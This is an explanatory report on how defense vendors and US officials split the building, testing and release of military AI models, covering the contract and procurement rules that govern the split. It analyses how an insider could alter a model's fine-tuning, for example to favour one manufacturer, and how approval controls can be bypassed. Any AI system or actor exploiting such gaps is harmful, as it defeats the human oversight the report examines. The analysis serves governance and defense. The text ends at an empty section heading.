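# How defense contractors and government personnel divide the work of building military AI models

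## The stages of building a military AI model and the parties involved

The most capable AI models used by the US armed forces are commercial products. A private company trains a general-purpose model on a very large body of text, and that company or another adapts it to military work. Service members and civil servants then use it on a military network to summarise reports, plan supply, write software or search intelligence holdings. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys and fields AI for the US Department of Defense (the Department), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. CDAO (2025) described the Department's approach as "commercial-first" when it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

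Users mostly access the models through larger systems. GenAI.mil, the Department's unclassified platform, opened in December 2025, and more than 1.3 million Department personnel used it in the first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the platform in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On classified networks, the best-known system is Maven Smart System, a toolkit from the software firm Palantir that includes other companies' models.

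Private engineers therefore do most of the building, while public officials are responsible for how the models are used. The two groups share the power to change what a model does once soldiers depend on it. The number of people who must agree before such a change takes effect depends on which company holds which files, who may install them, and who has to sign off.

### One model, stage by stage

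Suppose a Navy command wants an assistant that reads engine maintenance records and drafts repair recommendations. The work starts with pre-training, long before the Navy is involved. A frontier developer (a company, such as OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose models) runs general text through a network and repeatedly adjusts the network to better predict the next fragment of text. The result is the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the means to run them can use or alter the model. Pre-training is so expensive that the developer does it once and sells the result to all its customers, and the Department normally has no say in what text is used.

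Next, someone has to select the military data. The command owns the maintenance records and decides which may leave its files. Someone then cleans the records and turns them into examples, such as a fault report paired with the recommendation a good engineer would have written. A careful command also holds back some examples for testing, because a model trained on the test examples can score well without learning anything of general use.

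Fine-tuning is further training on those chosen examples. It takes much less computing than pre-training, a small team can do it, and it can change a model's knowledge and its habits, including which requests it refuses. The result is either a new set of weights or a small file of adjustments applied to the old ones. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) refers to "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, but "tuned" can loosely mean only that a model has been given a system prompt, the standing instructions that software places ahead of every conversation. The difference affects who can change a model's behavior. Anyone with access to the settings can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, whereas fine-tuning requires training computers and either the weights themselves or a service that the developer provides.

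The safety stack is separate from the model's weights and consists of filters on requests and answers, classifiers (smaller models that flag particular kinds of content) and monitoring of the logs. An engineer can loosen a filter without changing the weights, or replace the weights without changing the filter, so checking one does not verify the other.

Several parties share the testing. The developer tests the model's general ability and potential for misuse before selling it. Whoever builds the model into a larger system tests whether the two work together. Only people who know marine engines can judge whether the repair recommendations are good, and those people work for the Navy.

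At release, the new version goes onto servers attached to a military network, after a government officer has accepted the risk of running it there. The cycle then restarts with the next update, which may bring new weights, a new filter or a new system prompt. Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that "every month this industry changes — maybe every week", as Vincent reports. If the developer releases an entirely new model, the Navy's fine-tuning does not carry over, and somebody has to repeat that work and the tests.

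### Who touches each stage

Besides the frontier developer, two other kinds of private company take part. An integrator builds another company's model into a military system, as Palantir does with Maven. A cloud host runs the accredited data center in which the model operates. Oracle, for example, has said publicly that it runs ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, some of them for Top Secret work (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The term "vendor" covers all three.

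On the government side, CDAO buys models and places them on shared platforms. The using command is the military organisation that wants the model for a task. The authorizing official is the government officer who accepts the security risk of running a system on a military network. For a commercial model the work usually falls out like this:

| Stage | Frontier developer | Integrator | Cloud host | CDAO | Using command | Authorizing official |
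|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains the model | – | Sometimes rents out computers | – | – | – |
| Selecting military data | Advises on format | Cleans and formats records | Stores records | Runs shared data platforms | Chooses and releases records | – |
| Fine-tuning | Trains, or offers a training service | Sometimes trains | Supplies computers | Sometimes pays | Lends experts to grade answers | – |
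| Safety stack | Builds filters and classifiers | Sets access rules in its software | Logs activity on its servers | Negotiates terms | Sets local rules of use | Reviews security controls |
| Testing | Tests ability and misuse | Tests the combined system | – | Sometimes runs trials | Tests on its own tasks | Reads the results |
| Release | Delivers weights or runs the service | Connects model to users | Installs and runs the model | Offers it on shared platforms | Configures it and seeks approval | Accepts the risk |
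| Updates | Produces new versions | Swaps versions | Installs them | Brings in new suppliers | Reports faults | Decides whether approval still holds |

The Department's published cloud rules determine most of what happens when a model is released. The rest follows ordinary commercial practice, though a contract can change any of it.

One company may fill several of these roles. Google trains Gemini and also runs data centers, so a command that uses Gemini on Google's own cloud deals with one organisation for two of the roles in the table. The developer of an open model, whose weights anyone may download, can have no further role after pre-training. Michael counted open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies separately when he explained the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy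 their AI* (2026). The integrator may prove the most durable of the private parties. Palantir stayed on Maven when the model inside it changed. After the Department fell out with Anthropic over contract terms, Michael said that all the Palantir work had moved to other models months before September 2026.

At release, the model must meet security requirements that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets for the Department's systems. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide for companies that host military data, sets out two steps. First, at the levels that carry sensitive data, an independent assessor usually examines the cloud service, DISA's staff review the findings, and DISA's authorizing official grants a provisional authorization to that one service, never to the company as a whole. Then the using command's authorizing official must accept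 the risk of putting that command's information there. Both officials approve the security of the service, and neither certifies that the repair recommendations are sound.

The guide covers every company that helps provide a service hosting the Department's systems, data or applications. If one firm's software runs on a second firm's platform in a third firm's data center, all three must comply, and the firm with the contract is responsible for the others' compliance. The guide does not cover a pre-training run on a developer's own computers that uses no military data.

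How much work is left for the command depends on what it buys. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a command that rents bare infrastructure must secure everything above the physical hardware. If it buys a finished application, the host secures the hardware, operating system and application, and the command configures only how people use it. A command that buys a chat assistant therefore controls very little of the system, while one that loads model weights onto rented servers controls nearly all of it or hires an integrator to do so. DISA requires a written service-level agreement that specifies how these responsibilities are divided.

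### Impact levels 5, 6 and 7

The Department grades cloud services by impact level, a number that reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. Level 5 covers unclassified national security systems and the more sensitive kinds of controlled unclassified information (unclassified material that law or policy still protects). Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. DISA requires a Level 6 service to run on infrastructure separate from all the host's other infrastructure, and users reach it over private connections to the Department's Secret network. The Level 6 service is normally a close copy of the commercial one, but it gets changes made to the commercial version only when someone transfers them.

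Level 7 is less clearly defined. Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA removed a section on services beyond Level 6 from its cloud guide "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, which lists changes to an earlier edition. DISA's 2025 guide for commands that use cloud services leaves missions above Secret to other policies. Yet the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements are to deploy at both Levels 6 and 7. Outsiders can follow the approval rules for models at Levels 5 and 6 in some detail, but can learn very little about the rules for Level 7.

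### Separation of duties and two-person integrity

Separation of duties means that no one person or organisation may perform every step of a sensitive change. Accountants faced the problem of the lone insider long before programmers did. A clerk who can both order goods and approve the payment can invent a supplier and pay himself. Firms therefore give ordering, receiving and paying to different people, so that the theft requires an accomplice.

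David Clark and David Wilson applied the rule to computer security in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security at the time concentrated on who could read a secret, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care at least as much about who can alter a record. In their integrity model, users may change protected data only through certified procedures, as a bookkeeper may change the accounts only by entries that balance, and whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. The rule applies fairly directly to model weights, so the engineer who writes a fine-tuning job should not be the person who deploys the resulting model to users.

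The government's general rule on separating duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53, 2020). It requires each organisation to decide which duties to separate, document them, and grant access accordingly. In commentary reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST describes the aim as reducing "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For example, staff who administer access should not also administer audits. NIST adds that organisations should consider all their systems together, because violations can span several of them.

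STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AC-5, the control on separation of duties, under the moderate and high baselines. DISA builds Levels 4 to 6 on those baselines, so a cloud host at those levels has to meet AC-5. The developer's training computers may not be subject to the same requirement. An engineer with editing rights on those computers and installation rights on the customer's network could both change a model and install it, even if each system looked properly run on its own.

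Two-person integrity is a different safeguard, in which two people do the same step together. The Committee on National Security Systems, which issues security rules for sensitive US government systems, applies the term only to cryptographic keys. It requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to the keys, each able to detect an incorrect procedure. The committee uses "two-person control" for the equivalent practice in nuclear command and control. NIST's *dual authorization* extends the idea to other resources. Applied to a model, two-person integrity would require two engineers at the terminal whenever anyone copies the weights. Under separation of duties, one engineer could train the new version and another could install it days later, without the two working together.

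### The smallest coalition

One way to compare arrangements is by the size of the smallest coalition, the fewest people or organisations who could together carry a given change from proposal to users. Finding it means listing the steps the change needs and who can perform each, then identifying the smallest group that covers them all. If a change can reach users by several routes, the route that needs the fewest sets the number.

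Suppose someone wants to change the Navy's assistant so that it recommends one manufacturer's pumps. This requires editing the model (altering the examples and running the fine-tuning) and publishing it (putting the new weights where sailors will use them). If the developer's fine-tuning engineer can do both, the smallest coalition that can make the change is one person. If the developer gives publishing to a release engineer in the same company, the change takes two people, but the company can still make it alone. If the fine-tuning engineer instead keeps both rights, but a release officer at the Navy command must approve the model before it reaches the servers, the change takes two people from two organisations. With both measures in place, it takes three people from two organisations.

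Ways around the normal process can easily reduce these numbers. The smallest coalition is again one person if an emergency procedure lets the engineer publish first and seek approval later, or if an administrator's account can edit the model and grant itself any other permission. This can happen on either side of the contract. If the command holds its own copy of the weights and allows one of its data scientists to both fine-tune and install the model, that civil servant can act alone.

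The measure also assumes that the people it counts act independently. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, opens with two robberies that defeated this kind of control. In 1983, robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow threatened the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination, after an employee had told them whom to look for. In 2004, a gang seized the families of two Northern Bank officials in Northern Ireland, and the officials, who both had vault keys, let the thieves take £26.5 million. An order from a shared superior is milder pressure, but it can have the same effect on the count.

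A more ordinary weakness of the smallest coalition is that it counts approvers without showing whether they understand what they approve. Nobody can check a model by reading its weights the way an auditor reads a ledger. The Navy's release officer is likely to see a version number and a summary of test results, and the developer may have written both. Under NIST's definition of dual authorization, each person must be capable of detecting a wrong procedure. An officer who cannot do that raises the count without making the change any harder. Whether she would notice the favoured pumps depends on whether somebody on her side wrote test questions about pumps and kept them from the engineer.

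## What the 2025 and 2026 agreements assign to each side

The Navy's release officer may see only the developer's own test results, depending partly on what the two sides agreed when the Department bought the model. The Department signed agreements with four frontier developers in the summer of 2025 and with eight companies in May 2026, and a lawsuit has since made part of the contract text public. The released passages cover in some detail what the companies and the Department will tell each other, but contain much less about who may change a model and who has to approve the change.

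### The 2025 awards and the money behind them

CDAO made the first award, to OpenAI, in June 2025 and announced all four, including those to Anthropic, Google and xAI, on July 14. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million. CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four companies were to compete for task orders, which are separate pieces of work that a buyer places under a standing agreement.

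A ceiling is the most the buyer may spend under an agreement, and an obligation is the money it has legally committed. The Department's award notice, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, lists OpenAI's agreement at a value of $200 million, with $1,999,998, or about one percent, obligated at award. HigherGov's record, last modified at the end of March 2026, shows the agreement running a year longer, to June 2027, and its potential value up by one dollar. By the time of that update, OpenAI had also agreed to work on classified networks.

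The Army draws the same distinction for much larger deals. It calls the $10 billion in its Palantir agreement a maximum, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). Matthew Steckman, president of the drone and weapons maker Anduril, said when the company signed a $20 billion agreement in March 2026, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle."

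Two million dollars would pay for a small team's work for a year or two but is far less than the cost of pre-training a frontier model, so the Department was mostly buying advice, adaptation and access to models that the companies had already built for other customers. The sum is also a poor guide to how much the armed forces depend on a developer, because they also pay developers and get models through other arrangements. U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, awarded OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training" in October 2025, and HigherGov lists the whole amount as obligated. The journalist Jack Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that this is about 75 percent more than OpenAI's CDAO award had brought in. Anthropic's model, Claude, ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven, under an arrangement separate from Anthropic's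 own award.

In 2025 the vendor's usage rules still applied. When OpenAI won its award, Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the condition that "All use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". In January 2026 the Department set out to end conditions of this kind.

### The documents released in September 2026

The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the four 2025 agreements and later amendments. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes these documents. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over the use of its articles in training, but most of what follows rests on contract language that it quotes.

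All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four also accepted the same provision on two-way information sharing. The companies brief the Department on how their models perform, how other customers use them and where the technology is heading. They also comment on the Department's strategy for adopting AI, which means they advise their customer on how much to buy. Google was to give classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible deployment. Engineers and policy staff from all four were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

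In return, the Department may give the companies briefings on its missions and on threats, its plans for future AI adoption, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. Sharing these datasets makes sense during development, because a company needs to see maintenance records to build a good maintenance assistant. But the datasets become much less useful for testing a model once its developer has them, unless the Department shares one set and holds back another. The provision does not prevent the Department from doing this, but The Intercept quotes no clause that requires it.

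The contracts also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of their own coming models. The stated reasons are that frontier developers see the next wave of technology before anyone else and that the Department wants to avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit them. She sees a conflict of interest and would rather rely on independent assessment. The forecasts are still useful, because only the developer can describe a model it has not yet released. They become a problem if the Department has no other assessment to compare them with, and the quoted text names no outside assessor.

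The documents come closer to assigning a duty on fine-tuning. All four agreements describe future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models to address real-world challenges", with intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as examples, but that phrase doesn't specify who does the refining. OpenAI's amended agreement includes the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's required deliverables, so OpenAI refines the models and does at least some of the testing, though a command could also run its own tests.

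The scope of that heading is unclear because the government blacked out everything beneath it in the version dated February 27, 2026, which extended the work to classified networks. The text is legible in an earlier version, which defines mission models partly by their "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Department both call that version a draft. The Department's lawyer had first confirmed it as the signed contract. Until the Department supplies the final text, other clauses quoted from the released pages may also come from a draft.

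The February 27 version adds that OpenAI will place engineers inside military organisations to help government employees install and use the system. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. This is probably the most important missing passage for finding out which side checks the other. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but that is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, since The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

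The amendments also added new deliverables, but the government withheld the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A foreign intelligence service might well learn something from a list of classified tasks. Corporate confidentiality protects a company's commercial interests, and it can cover information an outside reviewer would want, such as how the company tests its product.

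### The January 2026 strategy memo

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) to senior leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors. It was one of three memoranda from that day on AI, data and innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as setting a wartime pace. Two of the strategy memo's instructions directly concern how vendors and officials divide power over a model.

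Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). The deadline passed on July 8, 2026. Under such a clause, a vendor may not use the contract to forbid what the law allows, so a company's own policy against helping to select targets, for example, has no force. According to Defense One, the clause holds AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, rather than a higher one.

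Hegseth also told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This instruction is broader because developers enforce usage policies through technical controls as well as written terms. A developer that bans weapons design, for example, will normally train its model to refuse such requests and add filters to catch those the model doesn't refuse. Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the instruction as covering both the controls and the written terms. If she is right, the controls must be loosened before the Department can use the model as Hegseth wants. When the developer keeps the model's weights, only the developer, or someone using tools it supplies, can do that. The instruction would therefore give vendors' engineers more work on the model, although it was meant to reduce vendors' say over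 military use.

The memo also changes what the Department means by responsible AI. In it, Hegseth ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. Three days later, he said in a speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." According to a legal analysis on LexBlog, the Department now accepts no usage-policy limits beyond those in statute.

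The Barrier Removal Board may matter as much to checks on military AI as either instruction. It meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. DISA's cloud guides and many of the testing rules that a command follows before release are Department policy, so the board could apparently waive some of them. It may not want to touch security rules, but a decision inside the Department could remove a step in the approval process that looks fixed.

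On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads the Department's contracting policy office, issued templates for buying large language models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which draws on DefenseScoop's account. The templates implement a White House policy on "unbiased" models. Under that policy, a vendor that sells another company's model may have to disclose the classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters it has added, which would let a command see the vendor's changes. The policy does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. Commands may therefore not get these disclosures for classified networks, where a hidden change could do the most harm.

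### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. In *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, The Decoder presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but the announcement did not include the contracts.

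The eight companies do quite different work. Nvidia designs chips, for example, while Oracle mainly hosts other companies' models. A phrase about lawful use covers what the customer may do with each company's product, but not which company keeps the weights or installs an update. Reflection is an odder choice. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it had not announced a commercial product when the Department signed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

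Michael argues that the Department should have many suppliers because relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. That model might have fallen behind its rivals, he told the reporters Vincent spoke with. His argument is sound, and it applies to control as well as quality. A single supplier can stop the service for everybody, but with several suppliers, users can move to another model. However, adding suppliers does not enlarge the smallest group that could change any one model, and the Department has to understand each new supplier's staff and release process.

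In a July 6 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements, including changes proposed during negotiation. She asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and why the Department chose Reflection. She also asked how the Department validates AI-generated targeting information, how it chooses a model for a task, and what internal testing it does to compare the accuracy of different providers' models. An answer to the last question would show whether the Department has its own test staff or depends on the companies' figures. She set a deadline of July 20. The Intercept's lawsuit led to the release of the contract pages in September.

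### Why other transaction agreements are thinner

The 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were other transaction agreements, which Congress allows the Department to use outside the ordinary procurement rules. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses for matters such as changes, termination and disputes. Far fewer terms are preset in an other transaction agreement, and the parties negotiate the rest. OpenAI, for example, is exempt from federal cost accounting standards and needs no subcontracting plan, according to its record on HigherGov.

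Under ordinary procurement, the government has powers that no private customer has, including ordering changes and ending the contract for its own convenience. In exchange, the Contract Disputes Act gives the contractor some protection. A contractor that objects usually has to keep working and file a claim afterwards, and if it wins, it normally receives money. Tillipman explains that this protects a company's finances fairly well but does little to stop the conduct the company objected to.

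According to the Department's guide, the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements. The parties can copy the Act's procedures into their agreement but are not required to. If the agreement includes no dispute process, the parties may have only what general federal law provides. The same is true of remedies and the right to end the agreement. When the model reaches soldiers through an integrator, the developer's rights may lie in a contract with the integrator, to which the Department is not a party.

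Ownership is also negotiable. In August 2025 the Department published a guide to intellectual property strategies for AI programs. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) summarises the guide's aim as securing the rights needed to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. Maintaining and upgrading a fine-tuned model could easily require its weights or training examples. Whether the Department gets either depends on the agreement.

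Public disclosure is weaker as well. USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, does not have to list other transaction agreements, because they fall outside the acquisition regulation. An older procurement database did list them, but Poulson, who found that the Cyber Command deal had attracted almost no notice, adds that in February 2026 it began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account. Companies can fill part of the gap by publishing terms themselves, as OpenAI did for some of its February agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* credited the company for this but argued that the public needed more before it could trust the safeguards.

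The Department's main reason for accepting these drawbacks is speed. "Speed defines victory in the AI era", Michael said when the strategy came out. In his memo, Hegseth judges the danger of moving too slowly to be greater than that of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. A negotiated agreement also suits companies that have never organised themselves around federal contracting rules, and the parties can amend it quickly. OpenAI and the Department negotiated their February agreement in a few days. After hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and users began a boycott, the two sides had new language on domestic surveillance ready by March 2. Changing the regulations would have taken far longer. However, the parties can loosen the terms just as quickly, and the public may not hear about it.

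### Tillipman's case against governing by contract

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the United States is now making military AI policy through these agreements and that they are inadequate for that purpose. Unlike a statute, which binds everyone and passes through public debate, a contract binds only those who signed it. Two companies selling similar models may therefore work under different limits, and those limits end when the agreement does.

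Much of Tillipman's argument concerns who interprets the terms. Anthropic wanted explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and wanted to keep the power to enforce them. OpenAI accepted limits that refer to existing law and Department policy. When a commander proposes a legally doubtful use, the government decides whether the law permits it. Under a clause like OpenAI's, that decision also determines whether the contract permits it. The company can dispute the interpretation months later. Tillipman also doubts that ending the contract would help, because termination withdraws the whole product, and only after the objectionable use has happened. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it running until there was a replacement.

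Tillipman thinks the technical controls in OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on offer, since a filter can block a request at the moment someone makes it. But if the filter blocks a lawful request, the agreement has to settle whether the filter or the "any lawful use" clause prevails, and she takes Hegseth's memo as a sign of which the Department would choose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped the quality of the models would persuade the government to put up with the safety stack.

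The Department can reasonably reply that its officials answer to an elected president and to Congress, while OpenAI's engineers do not, and that Anthropic's limits would have let a private company overrule a lawful order through the way it built its product. Khlaaf, a critic of the Department's approach, told The Intercept that she worries about corporations making decisions in war that properly belong to states. Existing law also applies to the Department whatever a contract contains. Tillipman accepts this, but she objects that officials are now using private negotiations to work out how old laws apply to new technology, when Congress and the courts should be doing it.

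Her argument is strongest when applied to how models are used. It applies less well to the division of building work, because a contract is the natural place to record who trains, tests and installs a model, and no statute could list the staff for every update. A public rule can, however, set a minimum that the parties may not bargain away, such as requiring someone outside the company to approve each new version. DISA's security rules already work this way for cloud hosts, which have to meet them whichever company's model they run. The released contract passages contain no comparable rule for the model's behavior.

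The table sorts the four main duties by how much the public can learn about them from the released text, the announcements and the companies' statements. Blacked-out passages may well settle some of the points listed as open.

| Duty | Assigned | Left open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The Department may give vendors benchmark datasets and mission briefings | Who selects the training examples, and whether the Department keeps a test set to itself | Deliverables added by later amendments |
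| Fine-tuning | OpenAI tests, evaluates and refines its "mission models"; all four 2025 agreements expect repeated refinement | Who approves a refined model, and whether anyone outside the company tests it | The February 2026 text on mission models |
| Weights | OpenAI says its models stay in the cloud and that it keeps control of the safety stack | Who holds the military copy, who may alter it, and who keeps it when the agreement ends | The terms of the May 2026 agreements |
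| Release | OpenAI's engineers help government employees install and use the system; Department policy, separately from the contracts, leaves security approval to the authorizing official | Whether each new version needs a fresh approval, and who judges its answers | OpenAI's "System Oversight" section |

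## Work that US law reserves for government personnel

An official may have to approve a refined model even if the contract doesn't require it, because US policy reserves certain decisions for government personnel regardless of what the parties agree. Lawyers call work reserved this way an inherently governmental function. The doctrine long predates AI models, and it is clear about some steps in building one but offers almost no guidance on others.

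### The definition and its two tests

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (the FAIR Act) requires agencies to list the work that private firms could do for them. It defines a function as inherently governmental if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. This includes work that requires discretion in applying government authority or value judgments on the government's behalf. It normally excludes gathering information for officials or advising them.

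Officials and legislators have argued since the 1920s over which work to reserve for government personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inherently Governmental Functions* (2009). The Defense Department is often at the center of these disputes because of the nature of its work, the amount it buys and its mix of soldiers and civilians. Congress eventually asked the White House budget office for a single consistent definition, and its Office of Federal Procurement Policy responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The letter kept the FAIR Act's wording and added two tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014).

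Under one test, work is reserved for government personnel if it exercises sovereign power. Commanding troops and negotiating a treaty both meet this test, so a contractor may not do either, no matter how detailed its instructions are.

The other test is whether a contractor's discretion would commit the government to one course of action when others were open. A contractor may still make such a choice if existing policy sets the range of acceptable options and officials meaningfully supervise the work and give final approval. The letter also warns that a contractor's involvement can be so extensive, or its work so close to a finished product, that the official no longer has a real decision to make. This warning is the part of the letter most relevant to AI, because an official who receives a finished model and a page of scores has little left to decide.

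The letter also describes two kinds of work that contractors may do under official oversight. The first is work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions, such as helping to draft a requirement, which can itself become inherently governmental. The second is critical functions, which an agency needs to keep control of its mission. Contractors may perform these if the agency keeps enough skilled people of its own. Fine-tuning and testing could well become critical functions for the Department, which would then have to employ people who can do them, even if vendors do most of the work.

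The letter was originally addressed only to civilian agencies. The office called this inadvertent and corrected it in February 2012, in a notice listed in Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012), so the letter also covers the Department.

### The lists in the procurement rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for most federal purchasing. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text that defense contracting officers now use, bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions and gives 20 examples, several of which bear on AI models. Only officials may determine agency policy, which includes "deciding the application of regulations". Only they may approve the documents that define requirements and evaluation criteria, accept or reject a contractor's products, or direct federal employees.

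Another list covers work that contractors may generally do but that can become inherently governmental, depending on how they and the agency handle it. It includes helping to write statements of work, evaluating another contractor's performance, providing inspection services, and advising officials on what a statute means. Before a purchase goes ahead, the agency must give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. The White House budget office may review and change that determination.

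A DoD memorandum that took effect on February 1, 2026 also requires the determination to follow DoD Instruction 1100.22, the Department's manual for deciding which jobs go to service members, civilians or contractors. The determination must also confirm that the instruction does not exempt any of the work from private performance. This second requirement is broader, because the Department may reserve a job for service members for reasons unrelated to sovereign power, such as giving sailors the shore posts they need for their careers.

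The same memorandum implements 10 U.S.C. 4508, which covers acquisition work closely associated with inherently governmental functions. The Department may hire a contractor for such work only if its own personnel cannot reasonably be made available to do it. Department personnel must still oversee the contractor and perform every inherently governmental part of the work. The agency must also address any conflict of interest. All of these conditions would apply if a developer's engineer, working under an ordinary contract, helped the Navy command write the requirement for its maintenance assistant.

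### What the 2025–2026 rewrite changed

The administration has been rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation since 2025 but has left the sections on reserved work almost unchanged. The codified version, *Subpart 7.5*, says that contracts "shall not be used" for inherently governmental functions, and the rewritten version says "must not be used".

On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council (2026), which includes the Department and three other agencies, proposed to make the rewrite permanent. The proposal moves the text on inherently governmental functions from the part on planning purchases to the part on service contracts, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a summary from the law firm Schwabe, finds that the standard itself carries over. Comments closed in July,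 and Wiley reported that final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026.

The proposal's sunset process may matter more in the long run. The OMB (2026) announcement describes a review of the rules at least every four years. As Schwabe reads it, any section that no statute requires will expire after four years unless the Council renews it, although the text stays in force until a further rulemaking removes it. Congress supplied the definition of an inherently governmental function and the limits in section 4508, but the general ban on contracting out such work rests largely on regulation and policy, so it could come up for renewal like any other non-statutory rule.

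### Whether the rules reach other transaction agreements

The FAR's provisions apply to "contracts for services", and many of the Department's AI purchases are not service contracts. The FAR and the Department's supplement do not cover other transaction agreements, such as the 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither required anyone to certify in writing that OpenAI would perform no functions reserved for government personnel.

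The underlying doctrine probably still applies, because a company cannot acquire the power to command troops by signing an agreement under a different statute. The policy letter addresses the agencies themselves, and Instruction 1100.22 governs how the Department divides its work between government personnel and private companies. But the doctrine is easy to overlook because, without required paperwork, nobody has to check before signing. The Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive the instruction's procedures, since they are Department policy rather than statute. It could not waive section 4508, but it is also doubtful that section 4508 covers these agreements, because it refers to contracts.

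An ordinary purchase, such as a subscription to a chat assistant, can raise a similar difficulty because it looks partly like a software product and partly like a service. The June proposal defines a service contract as one whose primary purpose is "obtaining services". That definition would clearly cover hiring engineers to fine-tune a model, but less clearly cover buying access to a model that the vendor's engineers keep changing.

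### Four acts in the making of a model

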